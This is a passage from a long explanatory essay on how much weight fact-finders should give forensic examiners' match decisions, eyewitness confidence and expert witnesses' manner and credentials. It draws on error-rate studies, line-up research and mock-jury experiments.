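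The FBI began planning this kind of research after its examiners wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the resulting fingerprint study, published in 2011, found false positives in 0.1 per cent of comparisons and false negatives in 7.5 per cent. Examiners seemed much more careful to avoid incriminating the wrong person than missing the right one.

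Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with harder comparisons in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They took their non-matching pairs from searches of the FBI's current database, which is so large that a search can return very similar prints from different people. Each of 156 examiners received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs. The examiners did not know these proportions (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). The false-positive rate was 0.2 per cent, and Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased it.

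The main study of firearms examiners is *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2022), by Monson, Smith and Peters of the FBI Laboratory. They recruited 173 examiners from outside the FBI to compare bullets and cartridge cases (the metal shells that a gun ejects). Researchers have run similar studies of handwriting and palm prints. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* summarises the palm print studies.

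| What examiners compared | Examiners | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (2011) | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints (2025) | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Palm prints | 226 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets | 173 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Cartridge cases | 173 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Handwriting | 86 | 3.1% | 1.1% |

The studies differ in difficulty and in how they calculate the rates, so the table can't be used to rank the disciplines exactly. But it shows that a declared match is strong evidence under test conditions. In the 2025 fingerprint study, examiners declared a match for 62.6 per cent of the matching pairs and 0.2 per cent of the non-matching pairs, a likelihood ratio of roughly 300.

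How far that should move a fact-finder depends on the base rate. If the odds are even before the comparison, a ratio of 300 makes the match more than 99 per cent likely to be right. But if only one in a hundred of the people examiners compare with a mark left it, a match raises the odds from 1:99 to about 3:1, and roughly a quarter of declared matches will be wrong. This could happen when a computer search supplies the suspects. *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates*, a 2025 talk, describes how Oregon runs most of its firearms evidence through a database and passes promising leads to three examiners. The speaker warned that this arrangement could generate false positives by design.

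Error rates also vary widely between examiners. One participant made most of the false positives in the 2025 fingerprint study. The published figures imply that this person wrongly declared a match for more than 10 per cent of the non-matching pairs, while the other 155 examiners together did so for about 0.1 per cent. A match declared by this examiner would have had a likelihood ratio below 10. In the firearms study, about 80 per cent of examiners made no errors with bullets, and 13 people made almost half of all the errors. A juror who hears that a discipline's error rate is below 1 per cent therefore can't tell from that figure how reliable a particular examiner is.

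A second opinion can help catch such errors. In the 2025 study, no two examiners made the same false positive, although 15 per cent of the false negatives recurred. But a majority can also be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite the palm-print study, in which an examiner declared a match on 45 occasions when the consensus was that the prints came from different people. The lone examiner was right on 36 of them.

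### Inconclusive answers

Examiners do not have to choose between a match and a non-match. They can also call a comparison inconclusive, and whether that counts as a mistake makes an enormous difference to the error rate. Monson and colleagues' own counts for the non-matching pairs show how much:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, bullets | Error rate, cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
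| Count them as acceptable | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) |
| Leave them out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) |
| Count them as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 1,460 of 2,835 (51%) |

Monson and colleagues defend the first method. Damage, corrosion or a worn barrel can leave too little detail for anyone to decide, and an examiner who says so has made no false claim about where the bullet came from. They argue that it would be misleading to combine such answers with false positives, because an inconclusive answer doesn't incriminate anybody.

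Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, prefers to leave inconclusive answers out of the total. The handwriting study he was criticising had also called these answers neither correct nor incorrect, but he argues that including them in the total in effect counted them as correct. Leaving them out raises the false-positive rate from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent. He also objects that the study counted only definite wrong answers as errors, so it did not count an error when an examiner wrongly said that two samples were "probably" by the same writer.

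Counting every inconclusive answer as an error seems too harsh, since some samples are unreadable. But never counting them as errors would let an examiner get a perfect score by never deciding anything, as Cole has pointed out. The problem matters most if examiners are more cautious in tests than in casework.

A fact-finder can avoid much of this argument by comparing how often examiners give a particular answer when the samples match and when they do not. Examiners declared a match for 77 per cent of the matching bullets and 0.7 per cent of the non-matching ones. A declared match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 109, regardless of how inconclusive answers are scored. The ratio for cartridge cases is about 81.

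The same calculation shows that an inconclusive answer is evidence. Examiners gave one for 65 per cent of the non-matching bullets and 20 per cent of the matching ones, so it was about three times as common when the bullets came from different guns. An inconclusive answer therefore favoured the defendant here, though a juror might reasonably take it to favour neither side. The ratio could be different in casework. Some laboratories, for example, don't let their examiners use differences in the fine scratches to rule out a gun, which produces more inconclusive answers for non-matching bullets.

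### Confidence and years of practice

Examiners can show doubt by choosing "inconclusive" or by rating a comparison as difficult. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs of prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated around 90 per cent of their definite conclusions, and most of those who changed their minds moved to "inconclusive". They were noticeably less consistent on pairs they had called difficult. Their difficulty ratings therefore gave some indication of how repeatable their decisions were, and an examiner who tells a jury that a comparison was hard is giving it a useful warning.

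Years of practice are less informative. Monson and colleagues found no correlation between firearms examiners' errors and their years of experience or type of training. They did not publish the figures, and with only about 35 people making errors on each type of sample, they could have missed a modest benefit from either. In the handwriting study, people with less than two years of formal training made more errors than the rest. They also gave more correct definite answers, because they were more willing to give definite answers at all. Training seems to have made examiners more cautious and their definite conclusions more trustworthy.

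A job title can be poor evidence of skill, as tests of passport officers show. Martire and Edmond note that Australia did not select or promote its officers for their ability to match faces. In 2014, White, Kemp and colleagues published tests in which officers had to decide whether a photograph showed the person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. On other face-matching tasks, they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but not because they had been in the job longer.

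Specialists who compare faces for court cases and investigations do much better. In a 2018 test by Phillips and colleagues, people looked at 20 difficult pairs of photographs and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Given a random matching pair and a random non-matching pair, the typical facial examiner would rate the matching pair higher 93 per cent of the time. The figure was 68 per cent for the typical student and 76 per cent for the typical fingerprint examiner, who is skilled at comparing images but not faces. The facial examiners could use their usual tools and had up to three months, so part of their advantage over the students may have come from extra effort.

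The gap between experts and novices is just as clear for fingerprints. In a 2011 study, Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy gave 37 qualified examiners and 37 novices the same comparisons. The hardest non-matching prints came from a database search for similar prints. Novices declared a match for 55 per cent of these, and examiners for fewer than 1 per cent. When the prints did match, novices said so 75 per cent of the time and examiners 92 per cent. A novice's "match" therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, compared with about 136 for an examiner's.

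Fingerprint and facial examiners therefore have a skill that untrained people lack, even if extra years of experience add little among those who already have it, as range restriction would predict. The passport officers seem never to have acquired this skill, although comparing faces was part of their job.

Fire investigators, like the two in the arson trial, have faced few blind tests, and the results of one were discouraging. In a 2005 exercise near Las Vegas, instructors set fire to two furnished rooms and let each burn for about two minutes after flashover, the point at which everything in a room catches fire. They then asked 53 investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. For each room, only three chose the correct quarter, while random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers. Results worse than chance suggest that many investigators relied on the same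 misleading signs. If so, the professor's colleagues might agree with him because they had all learned the same mistake.

### Are the tests realistic?

The most common complaint about proficiency tests is that they are too easy. The president of CTS told a national commission that he had faced commercial pressure to make them easier. One person who took the 1999 test commented that all the comparisons were very easy and that the test was a poor measure of proficiency, though another found it much like real casework. Garrett and Mitchell treat the error rate on these tests as a minimum for the discipline's true error rate.

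CTS says that nobody should use its results to calculate an error rate, because it did not design the tests for that purpose. Some examiners think that busy people resent the tests and rush them, which exaggerates error. This may be true of some test-takers, but the defence would be stronger if laboratories published their own examiners' scores.

Monson and colleagues designed their firearms study to be hard. They used steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns whose barrels and slides the factory had made one after another, so that different guns might leave similar marks. They also told participants to skip the check by a colleague that many laboratories would include. They therefore suggest that their error rates may be an upper limit for real cases.

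Participants still knew they were in a study. Monson and colleagues reply that this could affect accuracy in either direction, because people may take more care when someone is scoring them but less when nobody's liberty is at stake. They add that research rules required the examiners' informed consent, and that sending fake evidence to so many laboratories undetected would have been very hard and might have led to it being confused with real evidence.

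A single laboratory can run blind tests more easily. The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises test samples as ordinary cases. It had begun doing so for firearms and drug chemistry by 2016, and later added fingerprints. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, reports that examiners in blind fingerprint tests made no false positives, but they reported no match for 41 per cent of the test prints even though the right person was in the database. They made only two of these errors when the computer search had offered them the right candidate, so the search was responsible for nearly all the rest. An ordinary test, in which the examiner is given both prints, would not reveal this problem.

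Examiners who volunteer for studies may also perform better than those who don't. Of the 256 people who expressed interest in the firearms study, 173 took part. Monson and colleagues say there is no evidence that volunteers perform better, and they found no significant difference in accuracy between participants who dropped out early and those who stayed. That comparison gives some reassurance about the dropouts, but it doesn't cover examiners who never applied.

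*Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines how missing answers could cause a similar problem. Suppose examiners answer 600 of 1,000 non-matching comparisons and get 6 wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. If they skipped the other 400 because those were hard, and would have got 20 of them wrong, the true rate is 2.6 per cent. The 2025 fingerprint study is less open to this objection because, according to To and Cuellar, examiners could not skip or reorder the pairs, and the responses cover about 91 per cent of those assigned.

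In The Canadian Press' *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (2026), Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, says that most people who examine bullets and bloodstains in Canada are police officers, and that what they know about the crime can bias them. Volunteers in black-box studies don't have this information, so the studies could underestimate error rates in real cases even when their samples are unusually hard.

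### What courts ask for

Courts seldom ask to see an examiner's test results. Garrett and Mitchell found that American judges typically accept credentials and experience instead, and often refuse to let parties obtain proficiency data or use it at trial. In one federal appeal, *United States v. Vargas*, the court called a fingerprint examiner's qualifications "considerable". He had taken two FBI courses and other training, worked in the field for twenty years, and qualified as a witness in more than a hundred earlier cases. Those earlier cases show only that other judges had accepted the same sort of credentials.

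When judges do consider test results, they may set a low standard. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, barred FBI examiners from telling a jury that fingerprints matched, partly because nobody had established the method's error rate. The government asked him to reconsider, citing evidence that FBI examiners made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of proficiency test items. A defence expert who had worked at Scotland Yard said that if he gave his own examiners such tests, "they'd fall about laughing". Pollak agreed that the tests were too easy, but he changed his mind and let the examiners testify because there was no evidence that their error rate was unacceptably high. Garrett and Mitchell object that this gives forensic professions little reason to make their tests harder. They want judges to require proof of proficiency from any expert whose conclusions rest on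 personal judgement, and to let jurors hear the scores.

Canadian courts have been even slower to question whether forensic evidence is reliable. In *Justice Without Science*, Cunliffe and Edmond write that Canada had used fingerprint evidence for more than a century before a court seriously examined its reliability, in *R v Bornyk*, in 2017. Gordon writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026), that Canadian courts have admitted firearms comparisons for nearly 100 years, largely because examiners said they were reliable. Her *Bloodstain Pattern Analysis and the Gatekeeping Role of Canadian Courts* (2026) finds that judges similarly relied on the training and experience of experts who reconstruct attacks from bloodstains, although recent studies have found very high levels of error.

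Gordon thinks the firearms studies don't establish the technique's validity, and that their flaws may lead them to underestimate error. Monson and colleagues conclude from their own results that examiners are highly accurate. They disagree mainly about how far to generalise from volunteers who know they are being tested. Fully blind tests in ordinary laboratories could settle that, but further studies of the same design won't.

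Courts can adopt her practical proposals before the answer is known. She wants them to limit examiners to conclusions that the research supports, and Gordon, in slides on bloodstain evidence, adds that examiners should disclose error rates and what they knew about the case. Even if the firearms study's figures hold in casework, a likelihood ratio of about 100 would turn even odds into a 99 per cent probability that the bullet came from the gun, and odds of 1 to 20 into about 83 per cent. Neither probability justifies testimony that the gun certainly fired the bullet.

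## Eyewitness research: when confidence is informative

The best evidence that confidence can be a good guide to accuracy comes from studies of eyewitnesses. Eyewitnesses are not experts, but psychologists can stage a crime, show each witness a line-up and know for certain whether the witness has picked the culprit. Psychologists have run many such experiments since the 1970s, asking the witnesses how sure they were.

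### The older view

Early experiments found correlations of only about 0 to .20 between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy, and most researchers concluded that confidence was nearly useless. The survey *What People Believe about How Memory Works* called a single expression of confidence "at best a limited predictor" of accuracy. In that survey, 37.1 per cent of Americans agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict, while all 16 memory experts disagreed. Courts began to side with the experts, and in 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

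In 2011 the law professor Brandon Garrett published an analysis of the first 250 American convictions that DNA tests had overturned. Berkowitz, Garrett and two colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, write that 190 of the cases involved a mistaken eyewitness, and that Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of these. Virtually all the witnesses were highly confident in court. The usual version, repeated by Drew (2026) in *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, instead gives 161 as the number of cases out of 250 in which a witness confidently identified the wrong person in court.

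Many of these witnesses had not been certain from the start. In 64 of the 161 trials, the evidence showed that a witness had at first picked somebody else or nobody. In 34, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 15 they had said they never saw the culprit's face. In total, 91 trials had at least one of these problems, and some had more than one.

### How doubt turns into certainty

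Jennifer Thompson spent nearly five minutes looking at police photographs before she said of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then encouraged her. At the 1985 trial she confidently identified Cotton as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked out his photograph. Wixted and Wells argue in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017) that the legal system made the key mistake by ignoring her hesitation and relying on her later certainty.

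In experiments, telling mistaken witnesses "Good, you identified the suspect" raises their confidence by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, that moves an average witness above about 84 per cent of those who heard no such remark. The effect is smaller for witnesses who chose correctly, so the remark also makes confidence a poorer guide to who is right. After the remark, researchers asked witnesses how sure they had been when they made the choice, so the remark had changed their memory of their own doubt. A lawyer therefore can't recover a witness's original confidence by asking about it at trial.

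Officers can make witnesses more confident without realising it. In a 2001 experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe led some of the people running line-ups to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was not in the line-up. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident when the person running the line-up held this belief. Everyone who ran a line-up denied giving any feedback, and 95 per cent of the witnesses thought they had received none.

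### A properly run line-up

Wixted and Wells argue that confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police record it at the first identification and run the line-up properly. They set five conditions:

- The line-up contains only one suspect. The others, usually at least five, are "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out. The fillers fit the witness's description, and if a sketch or camera image led the police to the suspect, the fillers resemble that image too.
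- The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up does not know which person is the suspect.
- The officer records the witness's confidence at once, before anybody comments on the choice.

Fillers help the police detect guesses. A witness who picks at random from a lineup of one suspect and five fillers will choose a filler five times in six, and the police will know that the choice is wrong. Thompson saw only photographs of suspects, so any choice would have incriminated one of them.

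### Why the correlation looked weak

A correlation depends partly on how much accuracy rises with confidence, but also on how many witnesses are very sure or very unsure. Juslin and colleagues pointed this out in 1996. Imagine two towns, each with 1,000 witnesses, where confidence means exactly the same thing:

| Confidence | Share who are right | Witnesses in first town | Witnesses in second town |
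|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50 | 500 |
| Medium | 80% | 900 | 0 |
| High | 98% | 50 | 500 |

Scoring low, medium and high confidence as 1, 2 and 3 gives a correlation between confidence and accuracy of .15 in the first town and .47 in the second. Yet a juror should trust a highly confident witness's identification equally in both towns.

Real data show the same thing. Wixted and Wells obtained the original results of three experiments from the early 1990s, in which the correlations between confidence and accuracy averaged .37. The least confident witnesses were right about 61 per cent of the time and the most confident about 97 per cent.

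Those percentages also depend on a second change of method, leaving out witnesses who picked a filler. Courts never try fillers, so a juror needs to know only how often witnesses are right when they pick the suspect. Suppose that very confident witnesses choose the culprit 85 times, and choose an innocent person 15 times from line-ups that do not contain the culprit. They are right 85 per cent of the time. But if the line-ups are fair and have six people, only about one in six of the wrong choices, or 2.5, will fall on the suspect. That leaves 87.5 identifications of a suspect, and 85 of them, or 97 per cent, are correct. The percentage is higher because most of the mistakes fell on fillers and are no longer counted, not because the witnesses' judgement improved.

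### Accuracy at high and low confidence

Wixted and Wells averaged the results of 15 experiments in which adults rated their confidence from 0 to 100 soon after choosing. When witnesses who were 90 to 100 per cent sure picked the suspect, they were right 97.1 per cent of the time on average, and at least 94 per cent of the time in every experiment. Those who were 0 to 20 per cent sure were right 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. The likelihood ratios are about 33 for a highly confident identification and 1.8 for a hesitant one. These results compare different witnesses, as jurors have to do.

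The same pattern appeared in real investigations. In 2013, Houston robbery detectives took part in a study of 348 line-ups run by people who did not know who the suspect was. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for each suspect, so if an innocent suspect was no more likely to be chosen than any one filler, about three of the 72 suspect identifications would be wrong (17 ÷ 5) and about 69, or 96 per cent, would be correct.

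*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compares field data from Houston with a similar laboratory study of 6,230 people by Ayala and colleagues, in which the researchers knew who was guilty. In both, about 97 per cent of suspect identifications made with high confidence were correct, assuming that half of the line-ups contained the culprit.

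### What the exonerations can show

John Wixted has also used Garrett's cases to argue that witnesses rarely make confident mistakes at the first test. According to Berkowitz and colleagues, he told a jury in 2019 that 91 cases had a record of the first test, and that the witness was not confident in any of them. But those 91 are the trials where the evidence had revealed a problem, so they could not show how often a witness was confident and wrong from the start. The other 70 may include such witnesses. Only four of the 161 cases had a full recording of the identification, and most information about witnesses' early confidence comes from their own testimony at trial.

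A larger analysis that Wixted published in 2025 avoids part of this problem. Drew reports that his team examined more than 900 exonerations and found reports of the first identification for 208 of them. In 18, or about 9 per cent, the witness had made a confident mistake. In the other 190, the witness had hesitated, picked a filler or said that the suspect wasn't there. Confident mistakes at the first test therefore seem to be a small minority of the errors that lead to wrongful convictions. However, convictions that began with a hesitant witness may be easier to overturn, which would make confident mistakes look rarer than they are.

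### Biased line-ups and poor views

Critics and defenders agree that a biased line-up can produce confident mistakes. In a 2016 experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the line-up had the feature, highly confident witnesses were right about 66 per cent of the time. When everyone had it, or the researchers covered it up, they were right about 86 per cent of the time. Even 86 per cent is well below the usual 97 per cent, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why.

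The Houston estimate would also be too high if the line-ups were biased against innocent suspects. If innocent suspects attracted three times as many confident choices as the average filler, about ten of the 72 identifications would have been wrong, and accuracy would fall to 86 per cent. Researchers tested 30 of the line-ups by giving the witness's description to people who had not seen the crime. These people picked the suspect 18 per cent of the time, close to the 17 per cent expected by chance. The test can't detect some kinds of bias, such as when a witness has already seen the suspect's picture on social media. Wixted and Mickes fitted a statistical model that allowed for bias against innocent suspects and found no sign of it.

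The dispute in 2025 was mainly about witnesses who had a poor view. Wixted and Mickes argue that such witnesses usually realise their memory is weak and rarely claim to be sure. In the study by Ayala and colleagues, a third of participants confidently identified a suspect after seeing the culprit from a simulated 10 feet, but fewer than 3 per cent did so at 210 feet. Those few were right 89 per cent of the time, which is still high but means 11 errors in 100 instead of about 3. In a 2020 experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, accuracy at high confidence fell to 63 per cent at 20 metres, based on only 19 identifications.

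Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, found even worse results when 1,055 children and adults watched a theft through virtual-reality headsets. Children who gave the highest confidence rating were right about the suspect only about 56 per cent of the time. Adults picked someone with the highest confidence eight times in 426 line-ups, and none of those picks was the culprit. Both groups remembered poorly, perhaps because of the video quality or because there were two thieves to watch.

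The disagreement is partly about what counts as accurate. Wixted and Wells called confident identifications "remarkably accurate", which Moore and colleagues take to mean at least 95 per cent, so they treat 87 or 91 per cent as a failure. The larger question is how often real witnesses feel sure despite very weak memories. Mickes and Wixted have themselves written that confidence must stop predicting accuracy when memory is weak enough, but nobody has established how weak that is.

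### How many suspects are guilty

The police's choice of suspects also affects how far to trust a confident witness. Most experiments put the culprit in half of the line-ups. The next table applies the likelihood ratios from the 15 experiments to other base rates.

| Line-ups containing the culprit | Right at high confidence | Right at low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
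| 10% | 79% | 16% |

The researchers' model put the Houston base rate, the share of line-ups that contained the culprit, at about 35 per cent. Wixted and Mickes tested the method on Ayala's line-ups, withholding from the model which ones contained the culprit. It estimated 45 per cent where the true rate was 50, and 60 per cent where it was 61. Other police forces could have much lower base rates. In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators said they needed no evidence against someone before putting them in a line-up.

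Drew reports that by August 2026 many researchers supported Wixted's position, but the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments had shown how suggestion changes memories, still thought he overstated memory's accuracy. Wixted and Loftus agree about much of what the police should do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*, they wrote a paper with Wells and Garrett urging police to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, because the first test contaminates the memory.

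### What carries over to experts

In UC San Diego's *How Eyewitness Memory Can Serve Justice*, Wixted compares memory with DNA and fingerprints, which investigators try to collect before anything contaminates them. An expert's opinion can be contaminated too. A fire investigator could write down his conclusion and how sure he is of it before he learns that the owner was in debt or speaks to either side's lawyers. If he wrote "probably deliberate" in March and testifies in November that he is certain, the jury can ask what changed. Without the note, he may honestly remember, as Thompson did, that he was certain all along, especially if months of work for one side have helped persuade him.

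However, an increase in confidence is less suspicious in an expert than in an eyewitness. A witness normally learns nothing more about the culprit's face after the crime, but an investigator may receive laboratory results or hear a good objection from a colleague. Burgman's experts became more accurate after discussion. The record therefore needs to show each change in confidence and what new information the expert received.

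The confidence should also be about the particular case. *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* found that witnesses' confidence was informative after they had made an identification but not before. An investigator who says he can always recognise arson is making the same kind of statement as a witness who expresses confidence before making an identification.

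The 97 per cent figure does not apply to most experts, because it depends on fillers, the people in a lineup who are known to be innocent. An investigator choosing between arson and accident has no option that is known to be wrong, so there is no similar way to detect a guess. The closest comparison is with a witness who is shown only the suspect. Wixted and Mickes estimate that high-confidence identifications in that situation are about 80 per cent accurate, and even that figure is for recognising a face, not working out the cause of a fire.

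Recording confidence early also cannot correct a mistake that an expert brings to the case. Most of the investigators in the Las Vegas exercise chose the wrong part of the room without any lawyer to influence them, so writing down their confidence immediately would not have made their conclusions right.

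## Mock-jury experiments: what persuades fact-finders

In a mock-jury experiment, volunteers read or watch testimony and then rate the witness or give a verdict. Researchers randomly assign each volunteer to one of several versions, which differ in, say, the expert's academic degree or tone of voice. If the groups' reactions differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the expert must be responsible.

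Asking real jurors what convinced them is simpler than running experiments, but people often don't know what influenced them (Valez, Neal and Kovera, *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion*, 2016). In *Jurors' perceptions of Forensic Science Expert Witnesses* (2018), jurors said they had judged forensic scientists by their qualifications, demeanour, how confidently they answered questions and whether they worked for the government.

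### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating the more confident speaker as the better informed. It often works, because people who know more about a subject usually sound more confident. Suppose two friends remember different roads to a station. One is 90 per cent sure of her road and the other is 60 per cent sure of his. If both are well calibrated and their memories are independent, the odds from her memory are 9 to 1 for her road, and the odds from his are 1.5 to 1 for the other. Dividing the first by the second gives combined odds of 6 to 1 for her road, a probability of 86 per cent.

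The rule of following the surer friend fails when the two friends express confidence differently. Suppose that she, like Adler, says "90 per cent" about everything and is right 70 per cent of the time. The odds from her memory alone are then only 7 to 3 in favour of her road. If he is cautious, and is right 75 per cent of the time when he says "60 per cent", the odds from his memory are 3 to 1 in favour of the other road. Combining the two gives a 44 per cent probability that she is right, so a stranger who followed her would probably go the wrong way.

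Friends looking for a station have no reason to exaggerate how sure they are, because they both want to get there. But in a trial, each side can choose an expert who sounds confident and coach them to sound more so.

### How sure should a witness sound?

The main experiment on expert witnesses suggests that people do not simply prefer the surest one. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, showed psychology students a film of an expert testifying for the prosecution at a sentencing hearing. He said that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. The researchers left out students who would never impose the death penalty, since courts exclude such people from juries in capital cases. That left 299 mock jurors, each of whom had watched one of three versions:

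- In the low-confidence version, the expert's voice shook. He stumbled, corrected himself, sat awkwardly and asked the lawyer to repeat questions.
- In the medium-confidence version, he spoke clearly at a moderate pace, sat up straight and said he was "reasonably certain".
- In the high-confidence version, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain".

The jurors found the medium-confidence expert the most credible, and sounding nervous hurt the expert's credibility much more than sounding too sure did. The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen juror who saw the medium version would rate the expert higher than one who saw the nervous version about 95% of the time, and higher than one who saw the high-confidence version about 60% of the time.

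Excessive certainty may not have been what put jurors off. They did not rate the high-confidence expert as significantly more confident than the medium-confidence one, although people in a pilot study had. They found him less likeable and less trustworthy. Because voice, posture and wording all changed together, jurors might have objected to his loud, hurried delivery rather than to the word "certain". The nervous expert also asked to hear questions again, which could have suggested that he didn't know the case.

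The jurors also rated how likely they were to recommend a death sentence. Those who thought the expert knowledgeable and trustworthy were more likely to agree with him. After Cramer and colleagues controlled for those two ratings, his apparent confidence and likeability made no further difference. But confidence could still have mattered indirectly, because jurors thought the nervous expert much less knowledgeable, though he gave essentially the same evidence. The confidence heuristic predicts this effect. The researchers did not report a direct test, which would compare the sentencing ratings across the three films.

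They recommended that trial consultants teach witnesses the medium-confidence style, including the steady voice and good posture. If consultants can teach a composed manner, jurors can infer less from it about what the expert knows.

### Getting caught, and admitting doubt

High confidence can hurt a witness whose mistake is exposed. In experiments published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and colleagues had mock jurors read testimony from witnesses who turned out to be wrong about something. The error damaged the credibility of witnesses who had been sure of it more than that of witnesses who had expressed doubt, and the less confident witness could even become the more credible one. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people were judging the witnesses' calibration as well as their confidence.

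This is a sensible way to reason. A well-calibrated witness who says "90 per cent" is wrong one time in ten, and Adler is wrong three times in ten. A single error is therefore three times as likely to come from somebody like Adler. An error by a witness who had said "60 per cent" would be much less revealing, because even a well-calibrated witness makes four such errors in ten.

Jurors can reason this way only if they learn about the error. A lawyer may be able to show during the trial that an expert got a date wrong, but usually can't show that the fire had a different cause. So the professor in the arson trial could be badly overconfident about causes and still keep his credibility if he gets the small details right.

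Admitting doubt may also hurt experts' credibility less than they expect. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in 2018, in which 4,806 participants received advice before predicting uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice acknowledged uncertainty.

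This fits the result for the medium-confidence expert, who admitted some doubt in a steady voice. The younger fire investigator might do better to say "I put it at about 70 per cent" than "I could be wrong", although either way she admits she may be mistaken. However, everyone knows that the future is uncertain, whereas jurors may expect an expert to know what caused a fire that has already happened. *In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) cites surveys in which experienced jurors, judges and lawyers preferred experts who drew firm conclusions.

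Admitting the possibility of error can help an expert. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Nicholas Schweitzer in which a forensic scientist conceded that the analysis might contain errors. The concession made bite-mark evidence less persuasive but made fingerprint evidence seem more credible. Schweitzer suggested that the jurors already trusted fingerprints more. If so, the effect of admitting possible error may depend on what jurors believed beforehand.

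### Impressive credentials and difficult testimony

Psychologists distinguish two ways a message can persuade. People may follow the argument and judge its quality, or rely on something easier to assess, such as the speaker's title. They tend to do the second when they don't care about the subject or can't understand it. Jurors usually care, but expert testimony can be hard to follow.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether difficult testimony makes jurors rely on credentials. They showed 54 people from the Princeton area an hour-long film of a civil trial. The plaintiff said that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer, and each side called one scientist. In some versions, the plaintiff's expert had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In others, he had degrees from obscure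 colleges and far fewer articles. He either spoke plainly, describing liver disease in rats, or used technical words such as "hepatomegalocytosis". The defence expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language.

The published percentages imply these verdicts for the plaintiff:

| Testimony of the plaintiff's expert | Impressive credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 11 of 12 jurors | 10 of 16 jurors |
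| Plain | 9 of 14 jurors | 10 of 12 jurors |

Credentials seemed to help when the testimony was technical, but not when it was plain. Cooper and colleagues report a probability of .001 for the difference in verdicts (11 of 12 against 10 of 16), but these counts give about .18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer showed the same pattern and are better support for the effect of credentials.

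A later experiment by Cooper and Neuhaus used the same dispute and varied the expert's fee. According to Valez and colleagues, the fee made no difference when the expert spoke plainly, but when he used technical language, jurors found him less persuasive if he was highly paid. Difficult testimony may therefore make jurors pay more attention to whatever they can understand about the witness, whether it counts for or against him.

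Larger experiments have found that a higher degree improves an expert's image without changing the verdict. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three studies with 1,853 American adults, who read about a highway patrol officer accused of murdering a student. An expert testified that DNA from the victim's car door was the officer's. The expert had a doctorate in some versions and only a bachelor's degree in others.

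In all three studies, jurors thought the expert with the doctorate had slightly more expertise, but hearing that expert did not make them significantly more likely to convict. The first two studies together suggest that, among jurors equally satisfied with the explanation, if half would convict after hearing the less educated expert, about 51 per cent would convict after hearing the one with the doctorate (95 per cent interval 45 to 57). A modest effect is still possible, but one as large as the difference of nearly 30 percentage points among Cooper's jurors who heard technical testimony would not fit these results. However, Gittings's jurors heard only one DNA expert, so they did not have to choose between rivals.

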